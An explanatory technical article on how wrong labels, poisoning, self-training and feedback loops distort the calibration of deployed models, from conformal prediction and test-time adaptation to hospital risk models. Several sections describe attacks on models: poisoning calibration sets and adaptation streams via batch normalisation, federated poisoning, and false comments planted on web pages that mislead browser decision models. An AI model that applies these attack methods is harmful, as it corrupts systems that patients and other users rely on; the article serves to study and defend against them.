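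Both versions rely on the attacker not reacting to the probes. A full or empty set is easy to recognise, so an attacker who can see the sets could report honestly on those and lie about the rest. The limit for the second version allows for hostile flips, but it grows with the number of rounds in which the reports differ from the probe, and it guarantees practically nothing if 99 of every 100 rounds differ.

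### Poisoned calibration sets

Some operators set the threshold once, using a fixed set of labelled cases called a calibration set. With 1,000 cases and a 10% target, the operator sorts the scores of the correct answers from lowest to highest and takes the 901st as the threshold. If future cases come from the same source, the prediction sets cover the right answer at least 90% of the time. An attacker can take 20 cases with very high scores and change their labels to the answers the model rates most likely. Those 20 scores move to the bottom of the list, the threshold drops to the original 881st score, and coverage falls to about 88%.

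In *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) certify coverage against this kind of attack. The operator assumes that an attacker has altered at most k cases. A search then finds the most cautious threshold that any calibration set within k changes of the received one could have produced. The resulting sets keep at least 90% coverage of clean future cases, whether the attacker changed labels or changed inputs within fixed limits.

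In a simplified version, an altered case could originally have had any score, so the operator must move up one place in the sorted list for each altered case allowed for. Allowing for 20 means using the 921st score, which gives about 92% coverage if nobody has tampered with the data. Allowing for 100 means going past the end of the list, so the sets must contain every possible answer. The real method can be less cautious, because changing a label can produce only the scores that the model gives to the other answers.

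That certificate concerns average coverage, so an attacker might still be able to change the set for one patient or borrower. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, certify individual sets instead. They divide both the training data and the calibration data into parts, so an added or deleted record affects only one part. They train one classifier on each training part and score an answer by how many classifiers vote for it. They then calculate a threshold from each calibration part and keep only the answers that appear in enough of the resulting sets.

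With 11 calibration parts and a 10% target, the rule keeps an answer that appears in at least nine of the 11 sets. An attacker must therefore corrupt three parts to remove an answer that appears in all 11 sets, or nine parts to add one that appears in none. The certificate for a particular set gives the number of altered records it can withstand before an answer could appear or disappear, but doesn't guarantee that the set contains the right answer. The method guarantees 90% coverage only if the calibration data were clean.

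The protection from both methods depends on how accurately the operator guesses the number of bad records. Both also assume that calibration cases resemble future ones, but drift can make this false in a feed that runs for years.

### Forecasts that are calibrated on any sequence

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved a similar guarantee for probabilities. In each round, a forecaster states the probability of an event while an adversary decides whether it will happen. Both can use all earlier rounds, but the adversary must choose before seeing the current forecast.

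A forecaster who follows a fixed rule can't guarantee calibration, because the adversary can work out the next forecast. If it is below 50%, the adversary makes the event happen, and otherwise prevents it. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster who randomises can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, even if the adversary knows the probability of each forecast, as long as it doesn't know which one the forecaster will draw.

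*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) describes a proof by the game theorist Sergiu Hart. The proof starts with an easier game, in which the forecaster knows the adversary's probability for the next event and rounds it to one of N evenly spaced values. Rounding adds an average error of up to about 1/N. Chance adds about √(N/T) after T rounds, because more values mean fewer rounds for each. Choosing N = T^(1/3) balances the two errors, so the ECE shrinks roughly as 1/T^(1/3). Ignoring constant factors, that is 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million. By a theorem from game theory, some randomised forecaster can do as well without knowing the adversary's probability. Dai and Fishelson found a slightly faster rate, which reduces the error after a million rounds by about 5%, again ignoring constants.

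A forecaster can be calibrated on any sequence without being useful. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), rain falls every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on rainy days and 0% on dry days, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella.

The theorem also applies only to the outcomes that the forecaster sees. In a deployed system, those are the feed's labels, so the theorem protects only measured calibration. Suppose 20% of borrowers in one town default, but the credit bureau misses half of the defaults. In a second town, 10% default and the bureau records them all. The labels show a 10% default rate in both towns, so any forecaster that learns only from labels must behave the same way in both. A forecast of 10% is right in the second town and 10 points too low in the first, and no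 forecast can be less than 5 points off in both. Randomising helps when the forecaster doesn't know the adversary's next move, but it can't recover the true outcomes of past loans.

There is still a limit to the damage. Changing one label changes the count of events at one forecast value by one, so if both scores group together only identical forecasts:

true ECE ≤ measured ECE + share of labels that are wrong

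A forecaster with a measured ECE near zero and 1% wrong labels therefore has a true ECE of at most about 0.01. But ECE is an average, and an attacker can concentrate the wrong labels in one group. Suppose 10,000 borrowers include a group of 200, of whom 120 default, and a bribed clerk erases 100 of those defaults. Only 1% of all labels are wrong, but a forecaster calibrated to the records would predict a 10% risk of default for the group instead of 60%.

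## Wrong labels that lower confidence, and self-labelling that raises it

A miscalibrated model's confidence can be too high or too low, and each causes a different problem. Suppose a company's software acts on any answer with a confidence of at least 80% and passes the rest to a person. An overconfident model lets mistakes through unchecked, while an underconfident one makes staff review cases it would have got right. Random label errors tend to make a model underconfident, and learning from its own guesses tends to make it overconfident.

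### Label errors in a decision model

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured how wrong labels affect Laya, a decision model. Such a model reads a message and a question with a fixed list of answers, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and gives each answer a probability without writing any text. A language model wrote 2,818 training examples and 1,065 test examples. Khan and Misri replaced some of the training labels, trained Laya on the result and tested it on unaltered labels, so they measured something close to true calibration.

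Random errors changed a label to any of the other answers with equal probability. Confusable errors always changed it to the wrong answer that cleanly trained models gave the highest probability.

| Wrong training labels | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 93.5% | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10% random | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
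| 20% random | 83.5% | 71.2% | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
| 40% random | 78.1% | 53.8% | −24.3 points | 24.4% |
| 20% confusable | 79.4% | 72.2% | −7.2 points | 8.9% |

The flip-rate formula predicts this direction. If a message has a 95% chance of belonging to a particular topic out of 12, and a fifth of labels are wrong at random, only about 76% of the labels for such messages will be that topic. A model that matches the labels will assign the topic a probability of 76%, but its answer will still be right 95% of the time.

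An operator with only the corrupted labels would have seen Laya as slightly overconfident, when it was actually underconfident. If the test labels had contained random errors at the same three rates, Laya's answers would have matched roughly 78%, 68% and 49% of them, and its average confidence was three to five points higher than that in each case. An operator who responded by lowering its probabilities would have made the underconfidence worse.

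Temperature scaling was a second way the training procedure could lower confidence. The procedure sets aside a tenth of the training examples for this step, and in the noisy runs those examples also contained wrong labels. Even a network that had learned the right probabilities would have seemed overconfident on them, so the rescaling would have lowered its confidence. Khan and Misri point out that no run separates the two causes. A run with temperature scaling on clean examples would have separated them.

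Confusable errors reduce accuracy more than twice as much as random ones at the same rate, because they can make a wrong answer the most common label. Suppose a message has a 55% chance of being about logging in and a 45% chance of being about passwords. With 20% random errors, the labels are "logging in" about 45% of the time and "passwords" about 37%, so "logging in" is still the most common. If the errors instead turn a fifth of login labels into password labels, and a fifth of password labels into some third topic, the shares become 44% and 47%, and the model gives the wrong answer. Its confidence also falls less relative to its accuracy, which may be why the gap was −7.2 points rather than −12.3.

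Wrong labels can also raise confidence if they all replace the less likely answer with the more likely one. In the earlier example, the credit bureau misses three in ten defaults, so the lender's model gives repayment a probability of 86% when it should give 80%. An attacker who wants an overconfident model would choose errors like these.

The study is a preprint, and its evidence is narrow. Language models wrote all the examples and labels, and a second language model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. Each noisy condition had only one training run. The ECEs of the four clean runs ranged only from 6.6% to 7.3%, so chance is unlikely to explain a swing from +6.6 to −24.3 points, but the exact size of the swing is much less certain. At 20% random errors, the ECE was 13.1% with the full number of examples and 7.4% with half as many. Khan and Misri trained on a fixed file, so their results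 do not show how quickly a model's confidence would fall as bad labels arrived.

A network that trains long enough to memorise individual labels might behave differently. If it learns to give a wrong label nearly 100% probability, it might be just as sure of the same wrong answer for a similar new case. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Khan and Misri did not check whether Laya had memorised its wrong labels. They did find that going from 4 to 54 passes over 143 examples with no added label errors worsened calibration, raising the ECE from 6.7% to 20.6%, and did not clearly improve accuracy. They do not say whether the model became overconfident or underconfident.

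### Why ECE missed the change of direction

At 10% random errors, Laya had gone from overconfident to underconfident, yet its ECE was slightly lower than the clean model's. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so a bin whose confidence is five points too high counts the same as one whose confidence is five points too low. An operator who tracked only ECE and accuracy would have concluded that a tenth of the labels could be wrong without any effect.

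Average confidence minus accuracy shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident overall, but overconfidence in some bins cancels underconfidence in others. Adding up the gaps both with and without their signs shows how much each contributed. For the run with 10% errors, the totals are −4.6 points with signs and 6.4 without, so underconfident bins contributed 5.5 points and overconfident ones 0.9.

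The average gap must also pass through zero as it changes from positive to negative. If it changes linearly between the first two rows of the table, it reaches zero at about 6% wrong labels. A model trained on such labels would be better calibrated on average than one trained on clean data, because the label errors happen to offset its original overconfidence. This improvement disappears as soon as the error rate changes.

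A steady ECE can hide other changes too. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a fixed image classifier on 15 kinds of image corruption in turn. ECE was about 20% for both the first 1,000 predictions and the last 1,000, but the errors fell at markedly different confidence levels, so a correction fitted to the first group would not have suited the last.

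### Models that learn from their own guesses

Some models adapt after deployment without any labels. A classifier trained on clear photographs may meet fog or a dirty lens, and usually nobody is there to label the new images. Test-time adaptation updates the model using only the inputs that it classifies. Tent, a widely used method, adjusts a small part of the network to make its predictions more certain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which for two possible answers with probabilities s and 1 − s is:

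entropy = −s × ln(s) − (1 − s) × ln(1 − s)

Entropy is 0.69 when both answers have a probability of 50%, 0.33 when one has 90%, and zero when the model is certain. To see what lowering it does, let z = ln(s/(1 − s)), the raw score that a two-class network converts into a probability. One training step on a single image changes z as follows:

new z = old z + learning rate × z × s × (1 − s)

If the model gives "cat" 70% and the learning rate is 1, one step raises this to about 74% and seven steps raise it to 91%. If it gives "cat" 30%, seven steps lower it to 9%. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the model becomes more confident in its first guess whether or not that guess was right. If the model started out 70% confident in its guess on each of 1,000 images and got 700 right, it would be perfectly calibrated. Seven steps would make it overconfident by 21 points without changing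 any of its answers.

*Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) compares this process to pseudo-labelling, in which a model treats its own answers as labels. It also reports that confidence rises faster on more heavily corrupted images, where the model's answers are least reliable.

In a real network, all images share the same weights, so a change that makes the model surer of easy images can also correct its answers on hard ones. That is why people use the method. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that on ImageNet-C, a large collection of artificially corrupted photographs, Tent cut the error rate from 55.8% to 51.0% but raised the ECE from 5.3% to 12.6%. The paper's own method did better than Tent on both, with an error rate of 39.2% and an ECE of 8.7%, but its calibration was still worse than without adaptation.

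This harm occurred without an attack, and it does not require changing conditions. When Nam and colleagues ran Tent on small photographs with one constant type of noise, its calibration error rose steadily to about three times its starting value. According to *COME* (2024), if adaptation continues, accuracy can improve briefly and then fall quickly, until the model gives nearly every input the same answer with extreme confidence.

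The two-class example ignores the effect that images have on each other's predictions through shared weights. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (2023) ran Tent for 50 rounds and compared each image's probabilities before and after. For most wrongly classified images, the model's confidence in its original answer fell. Ranking images by this change placed a correctly classified image above a wrongly classified one about 89% of the time, compared with 58% for the adapted model's own confidence and 50% for chance. An operator who keeps a copy of the original model can therefore recover some of the information that adaptation destroys.

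Models can adapt without damaging their calibration. *Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) reported an ECE of 0.65% for a method that avoids minimising entropy, against 2.97% for one that relies on it. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) reported a method that raised accuracy from 39.8% to 65.9% and cut the ECE from 7.5% to 3.3%. The method distinguishes model uncertainty from data uncertainty, whereas Tent reduces all uncertainty. The training objective therefore seems to be the main cause of poor calibration after adaptation.

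All these ECE figures come from benchmarks with known answers. An operator who adapts a model because there are no labels cannot compute even measured calibration. The operator can still see average confidence, but it rises when the method works as intended.

### Poisoning a model that has no labels

The feed for these models is their stream of inputs, so anyone who can submit an input can influence what they learn. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that an attacker can use this to change the model's prediction for someone else's unaltered image.

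The weak point is a step called batch normalisation. The network computes many internal values for each image, and rescales each one by subtracting its average over the current batch of images and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose 19 images have values that average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and one of them has an above-average value of 1. An attacker adds a twentieth image with a value of 20. The batch average rises to 1, so the rescaled value of the image with a value of 1 falls from about 1 to 0, and the network loses whatever that value had signalled.

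The real attack adjusts the pixels of the malicious images to shift many such values at once. On ImageNet-C, when these images made up 5% of a batch, the model gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer for a particular image more than 92% of the time. This attacker knew the model's weights and could see the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. Wu and colleagues suggest blending in the averages from the original training data, which the attacker cannot change.

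Later attacks needed less access. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) assumed that the attacker could not choose where in the stream the poisoned inputs would appear. The models remained vulnerable even after adapting to a run of clean inputs.

In *FedPoisonTTP*, Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025) studied poisoning that spreads between users through federated learning. Ten simulated devices each adapted to their own images and pooled their changes in a shared model. Five were malicious and altered half the images in each of their batches. The table gives the accuracy of the five honest devices, which used Tent, on corrupted photographs in 10 or 100 categories.

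| Set-up | 10 categories | 100 categories |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.7% | 53.2% |
| Adaptation, no attack | 81.2% | 68.1% |
| Adaptation under attack, no sharing | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Adaptation under attack, shared model | 78.0% | 55.2% |

Almost all the damage came through the shared model. With 10 categories, adapting still clearly improved accuracy despite the attack. With 100, the attack removed most of the benefit, and under another adaptation method, which updates more of the model, accuracy on honest devices fell to 50.7%, below that of a model that never adapts. But half of the participants were malicious, which is a high share to assume for a large network of phones.

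One version of the attack is designed to make the model confidently wrong. It lowered honest devices' accuracy by less than one percentage point in both tests. Its effect on their confidence may have been larger, but Iftee and colleagues report only accuracy. The other poisoning studies also measure attacks by wrong answers, including a follow-up, *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024), which counts errors on clean inputs. The effect of poisoning on the calibration of self-adapting models is therefore unknown, although these models become overconfident even without an attack.

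### Altered inputs at the moment of use

An attacker can also ruin a model's probabilities by altering the input it is about to score. This doesn't change the weights, so the probability for the next clean input is unaffected.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, made small changes to images that altered a classifier's confidence but never its answer. The most harmful version lowers confidence when the answer is right and raises it when the answer is wrong. On photographs in 100 categories, it raised one classifier's ECE from 5% to 61% while accuracy stayed at 88%. The attacker did not need to see inside the model, and for half of the images the attack needed about 40 queries or fewer. Common detectors of altered images did much worse on these attacks than on attacks that change the answer. One detector separated altered from clean images perfectly when the attack changed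 the answer, but did hardly better than chance when the attack only raised confidence.

ECE was misleading here too. A second classifier was 93.5% accurate with an average confidence of 88.2%, so it was underconfident. An attack that raised its confidence to 97.4% made it overconfident, yet its ECE improved, falling from 6.4% to 4.3%.

Training a model to withstand altered images improves its calibration under attack but worsens it otherwise. Emde and colleagues used this training to keep an attacked classifier's ECE below 15%, compared with 47% without it. When there was no attack, the classifier trained this way had an ECE of 9.0%, more than twice that of the standard classifier.

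An attacker can target models that read web pages by writing something false on a page. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial decision models on 1,440 invented browser tasks. A page might show that A is 2 and B is 3, and ask the model to click "True" if A is greater than B. The attacker could change only a comment elsewhere on the page. The comment contained either a false conclusion ("A > B" is true) or false evidence (A really means −2 and B means −3).

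| Model and page | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13, clean page | 94.8% | 93.0% | 2.2% |
| Jev 1.13, false conclusion | 36.8% | 83.4% | 47.2% |
| Jev 1.14, false conclusion | 80.5% | 86.5% | 6.9% |
| Jev 1.14, false evidence | 27.2% | 79.9% | 52.8% |
| Luna Decisions, false evidence | 45.0% | 54.8% | 11.8% |

Jev's developer, TypeSafe AI, trains it to give calibrated probabilities. This evidently works on clean pages, though the probabilities are slightly too low. They are of little use on pages that someone has tampered with. The newer version of Jev resisted false conclusions much better, but false evidence still easily misled it. OpenAI's Luna Decisions at least gave lower confidence when the evidence was false, though not when the conclusion was. The tasks were artificial sums and comparisons, so the rates may not carry over to real websites.

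A confidence threshold gave little protection. Jev 1.13 answered 1,365 of the tasks correctly on clean pages, but the false conclusion made it get 838 of those wrong, 631 of them with a confidence of at least 80%. A little reasoning helped far more. Li and colleagues compared Luna Decisions with a general model, built on the same base, that wrote about 30 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning before answering. On 48 of the tasks, with instructions to treat outside claims cautiously, the general model was 96% accurate on the tampered pages, compared with 39% for Luna Decisions. It took an average of 1.9 seconds to respond, compared with 0.3 for Luna Decisions.

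None of these models learned from the pages, but an operator who retrained on a model's confident answers would turn the same attack into poisoning. Across the 1,365 tasks, 631 wrong answers passed an 80% confidence threshold, and at most 527 correct answers could have passed it, so at least 54% of the new labels would be false.

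## Hospital risk models retrained on records they have influenced

Unlike a self-adapting model, which learns from its own guesses, a hospital's risk model learns from what happened to real patients. The model estimates each patient's risk of an outcome, such as death or kidney injury, and alerts staff when the estimate passes a threshold. Staff may then change the patient's care, the outcome goes into the electronic health record, and the hospital later retrains the model on that record. Because the alerts can influence the outcomes, the labels can mislead the model even if they are all accurate.

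### Warnings that prevent deaths and warnings that cause them

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 similar patients would each have a 40% risk of dying with ordinary care. The model predicts this risk correctly, and it triggers an alert whenever the predicted risk is 25% or higher. Staff respond to every alert, and the extra treatment prevents half of the deaths. The hospital then retrains the model on only the latest records.

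| Round | Stated risk | Alert? | Deaths per 1,000 | Risk learned at retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 200 | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | No | 400 | 40% |

The first retraining lowers the estimated risk for these patients, so the model stops warning about them. Twice as many then die, and the second retraining restores the old estimate. Like Foster and Vohra's adversary, the hospital's response makes any fixed forecast miscalibrated, because 20% of the patients die if the model predicts a risk of 25% or more, and 40% die if it predicts less.

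"True risk" can mean a patient's risk with ordinary care or their risk with the care they get after the model's prediction. The original 40% was right in the first sense but too high in the second, because it didn't account for the effect of the alert. The retrained 20% was too low in both senses, because it triggered no alert and the patients got ordinary care. A doctor deciding whom to treat needs to know the risk with ordinary care.

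False alarms can do the opposite. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that wrongly predicts a patient's death. Doctors who trust the prediction may switch to palliative care, which relieves symptoms without treating the disease, and the patient then dies as predicted.

Suppose 30% of 1,000 patients would die even with full treatment. Staff withdraw treatment from a share of patients equal to the model's predicted risk, and everyone who loses treatment dies. The hospital again retrains on the latest records.

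| Moment | Stated risk | Deaths per 1,000 | Gap from recorded deaths | Gap from risk with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 30% | 510 | 21 points | 0 points |
| After one retraining | 51% | 657 | 15 points | 21 points |
| After two | 66% | 760 | 10 points | 36 points |

These figures follow from the flip-rate formula, with a = 0 and b equal to the stated risk. A calibration dashboard would show steady improvement while the model got worse, and the stated risk would eventually approach 100%.

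An alarm can also change the record without changing the patient's health. A doctor who sees a sepsis warning might record sepsis for a patient who does not have it. That label would be false, unlike the deaths recorded in the example.

### False alarms simulated on intensive-care records

Adam and colleagues simulated the false-alarm loop using MIMIC-IV, a database of real intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They used 31,269 stays between 1996 and 2019, with a death rate of about 10%. When the model wrongly predicted a death, they changed the label from "survived" to "died", with a probability that represented how far clinicians trusted the model. They left the test labels unchanged.

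The models started with a false-positive rate of 20%, meaning they flagged a fifth of the patients who survived. If clinicians always follow such a model, the records of 1,000 new patients will contain about 100 real deaths and 180 false ones, so nearly two-thirds of the recorded deaths will be errors. Adam and colleagues found that the false-positive rate rose with each update when clinicians always followed the model, even though the researchers reset the alert threshold each time to aim for the original rate.

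The amount of clean data made a large difference. In a test with a fixed threshold and an initial false-positive rate of 5%, the rate rose to 25% after 40 new patients for a model trained on 100 patients, but was still 5% after 440 new patients for a model trained on 1,000.

Hospitals often judge a model by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. In one test, AUC stayed stable while false positives multiplied, because the updates raised patients' scores without much changing their order. Calibration got worse after updating, but the study shows this only in graphs and doesn't report expected calibration error (ECE). It is also unclear whether the graphs use artificial data, as described in the text, or MIMIC-IV data, as labeled in the captions.

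The damage was slower when simulated clinicians trusted the model less. The researchers tried constant trust levels between 50% and 90%, and also let trust fall as the model's false-positive rate on the original data rose. Varying trust this way helped with one type of model but not with another, whose threshold rose so much that it seemed to make fewer errors on the original data. The simulated clinicians therefore trusted it more as it deteriorated.

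A follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), tested neural networks of different sizes, mostly assuming full trust. At an initial false-positive rate of 20%, the simplest model deteriorated much less than the larger ones, which could fit the false labels more closely. The threshold with the best immediate balance between missed deaths and false alarms had a false-positive rate of 19%, but a threshold with a rate of 9% gave a better AUC on average in later years. Both studies also tested remedies.

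| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Leave out every new patient the model flagged | Best in both studies |
| Leave out random recorded deaths until the total looks normal | Nearly as good (2020) |
| Leave out flagged patients with the lowest scores | Worse than random removal in 2020, some benefit in 2022 |
| Give less weight to patients who make the model worse on clean data | Second best in 2022, but slowed learning when there was no feedback loop |
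| Build the expected flip rate into training | Some benefit in 2022, at little cost |

Leaving out flagged patients removes almost everyone at high risk from the new records, so the calibration of the model's high probabilities depends on increasingly old data. This method also improved AUC on MIMIC-IV when there was no feedback loop, so its success on that dataset may not carry over to other hospitals.

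Finding the individual false labels was harder. On a set of credit records, none of three methods identified them better than chance. The follow-up paper reports AUC and classification scores, so the effect of its remedies on calibration is unknown.

### The cost of successful warnings

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated what happens when warnings work. The central quantity is the effective intervention rate, the share of correct warnings that staff act on and that prevent the outcome. The preprint used records of 130,000 patients from MIMIC-IV and the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, and the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the study in 2023. Like Adam and colleagues, the team used real patient data and simulated the model's effects.

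In the retraining test, a model predicted deaths in intensive care, and the researchers set its threshold to catch 90% of them. With an effective intervention rate of only 5%, one round of retraining reduced AUC from 0.82 to 0.74, compared with a model that had influenced no outcomes. The share of survivors who triggered false alarms rose from 56% to 73%. Most of the decline in performance came in the first one or two rounds.

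Successful treatment may not account for all of this. The simulation also assumed that 1% of patients whom the model correctly labeled safe would have a bad outcome because staff neglected them. If 100 of 1,000 patients would otherwise die and the model correctly labels 60% of the survivors safe, a 5% intervention rate prevents about 4.5 deaths, while neglect causes about 5.4. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining also harms a model without neglect, but their main figures combine the effects of treatment and neglect.

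They did examine calibration and found that retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as in the first example.

A model can also contaminate the labels for a different model. Vaid and colleagues simulated warnings about kidney injury and then trained a new model to predict deaths. The training data contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them linked to kidney injury. At an effective intervention rate of 50%, the warnings removed 185 deaths from the data. The new model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but the share of survivors it correctly identified fell from 63% to 54%. Its calibration also worsened, this time towards overestimating risk. This is surprising, since removing deaths from the training data should lower the estimates, and the paper's main text does not explain it.

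When two models run together, acting on one model's prediction can make the other's out of date before staff use it. For example, a patient given fluids after a kidney warning may no longer have the blood values used to predict death. In a simulation with 23,053 predictions, the number of invalid predictions depended on how often staff acted on a correct warning.

| Share of correct warnings acted on | Invalid kidney predictions | Invalid death predictions |
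|---|---|---|
| 10% | 118 | 141 |
| 75% | 5,841 | 6,962 |

A 7.5-fold increase in use led to about 50 times as many invalid predictions, so they grew roughly with the square of use, although Vaid and colleagues call the growth exponential. At the higher rate of use, the share of predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 45% to 33% for kidney injury and from 49% to 35% for death. This decline happens without retraining, so the remedy is to issue new predictions whenever a patient's care changes.

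When retraining models, Vaid and colleagues tried removing patients whose care had changed after a warning, or adding a variable to identify them. Neither method fully restored performance, and both require hospitals to record which warnings staff acted on.

### An early-warning system in Toronto

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, a 2025 poster by Colacci, Adam and colleagues, provides evidence from a working system on one of the main assumptions in these simulations. The system, CHARTwatch, has predicted which patients will deteriorate on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. The team surveyed clinicians and reviewed patient charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians said they had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. Agreement was associated with later action on the patient's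 care.

The alerts, surveys and charts were real, but the retraining results came from simulations based on them. The researchers considered an effective intervention rate of 10% the closest match to CHARTwatch. Contaminated labels changed AUC by less than 2% at each retraining, but the changes added up over time. One likely reason is that each retraining on accumulated data includes a larger share of records the model has influenced. Removing patients who had an alert but no bad outcome reduced the problem in the simulations.

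The poster does not report calibration, but we can estimate the effect. If alerts prevent a tenth of the bad outcomes among flagged patients, a model fitted only to the new records would estimate a true risk of 40% as 36%. This four-point error is much smaller than those in the worst-case simulations, but it could still move patients just above the threshold to below it.

Direct evidence of how deployed models perform is scarce. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a 2023 review, found that most studies of sepsis models in use did not report their real-world performance. Of the three that did, one reported an improvement and two reported marked declines. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, a paper on Sepsis Watch, warned that any retraining of the system would have to account for feedback loops.

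### Calibration drift and how to detect it

Drift also makes clinical models miscalibrated even when the models don't influence their labels, because treatments improve, hospitals admit different patients and doctors change how they work. If a new drug cuts every patient's risk of death by a fifth, the predicted risks become too high, but the patients' order by risk stays the same, so AUC may barely change.

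Real records show this pattern. In *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018) built seven types of model on US veterans' hospital admissions from 2006 and tested them on admissions from the next seven years. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, which covers kidney injury as well as deaths, reports that all the models kept ranking patients well while their calibration deteriorated. Random forests and neural networks drifted less than regression models.

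Davis, Greevy and colleagues developed a four-step system that monitors calibration continuously (*Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, 2020).

1. When a patient's outcome becomes known, the system pairs it with the model's earlier prediction.
2. It uses the pair to make a small adjustment to a calibration curve, which estimates how often the outcome occurs at each stated probability.
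3. It measures the distance between the stated probability and the curve.
4. It compares recent distances with earlier ones, in a window whose length adapts to the data, and raises an alarm if miscalibration has increased.

The system accurately detected drift in simulations and case studies. After an alarm, the hospital can decide whether to adjust the model's probabilities or refit it. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), where Davis works, describes this as an alternative to scheduled updates, which can be inefficient and sometimes make a model worse.

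But the system compares predictions with recorded outcomes, so recording errors can hide a real change. Suppose patients' risk of dying within 30 days rises from 20% to 25%, but the hospital starts missing a fifth of the deaths because they happen at home. The recorded death rate stays at 20% (0.8 × 25%), so a model that predicts 20% triggers no alarm.

Accurate records can also mislead the system. When treatment halves the deaths among patients with a stated risk of 40%, the system detects a gap of 20 points. Lowering the predicted risk to 20% would remove the warning that saved those patients. In the palliative-care example, the gap jumps to 21 points when staff start using the model, which should raise an alarm. The gap then shrinks with each retraining, so a test for rising miscalibration would not raise one as the model got worse.

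To correct for successful treatment, the hospital needs to estimate how many outcomes the model prevented. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive a formula for the risk that flagged patients would have had without the model:

risk without the model = observed risk among flagged patients − (model's effect on the overall outcome rate / share of patients flagged)

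Suppose the model flags 1,000 of 5,000 patients, 200 of those flagged die, and the extra treatment prevents another 200 deaths. The death rate among flagged patients is 20%, and the model has lowered the overall death rate by 4 percentage points. Since the model flagged 20% of patients, the corrected risk for that group is 20% + 4%/0.2, or 40%. If the hospital credits treatment with preventing only 100 deaths, it calculates a corrected risk of 30%.

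In simulations, the correction closely recovered the true performance. Without it, the estimated share of correct alerts was off by about 65% in relative terms when the model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points. The correction requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital cannot test whether it has accounted for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients. Withholding the model's output for some patients would provide a direct comparison but could deprive them of useful warnings.

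### When retraining still helps

Leaving a model unchanged also has risks. During the first wave of COVID-19 in New York, treatments and the mix of patients changed quickly, and survival models became less well calibrated. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models that were automatically tested for calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, in a window that moved forward 500 patients at a time, and updated when miscalibration exceeded a limit. They stayed calibrated through later waves and always outperformed their initial versions. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration worked better than the other updating strategies tested.

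More recent evidence also favours updating, though less clearly. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) used real glucose measurements from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes to predict weeks with repeated severe high blood sugar. They divided each of four datasets into six periods and compared ways of updating a model. Retraining on all past data, or on a random sample of it, gave the highest and most stable AUC. Retraining on only the latest period gave more erratic results and larger differences between groups of patients. The model that was never updated generally did worse than those trained on all past data, but was not always the worst. The study did not report calibration.

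These were existing datasets, so the updated models had not influenced the labels. In a 2020 simulation by Adam and colleagues, a model updated every year performed much better than an unchanged one when the labels were clean, but worse when false alarms altered them.

The two studies agree that retraining on all available data was among the best approaches and that relying on only the latest data did poorly. Old records dilute contaminated new ones, but they also slow the model's response to real change, as a low learning rate does. A hospital therefore needs to know how often staff act on alerts, and how often that changes the outcome, before it can choose a retraining policy.

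### From accidental contamination to tampering

None of these cases involved an attacker, but the flip-rate formula applies whatever changes a label, so someone who changed the same entries in a shared health record would cause the same damage. In Vaid and colleagues' test with two linked outcomes, an effective intervention rate of 5% erased only 18 of 1,074 deaths, yet the share of survivors correctly cleared fell from 63% to 58%, although simulated neglect may have contributed to the drop. An altered record could also affect models the hospital builds later.

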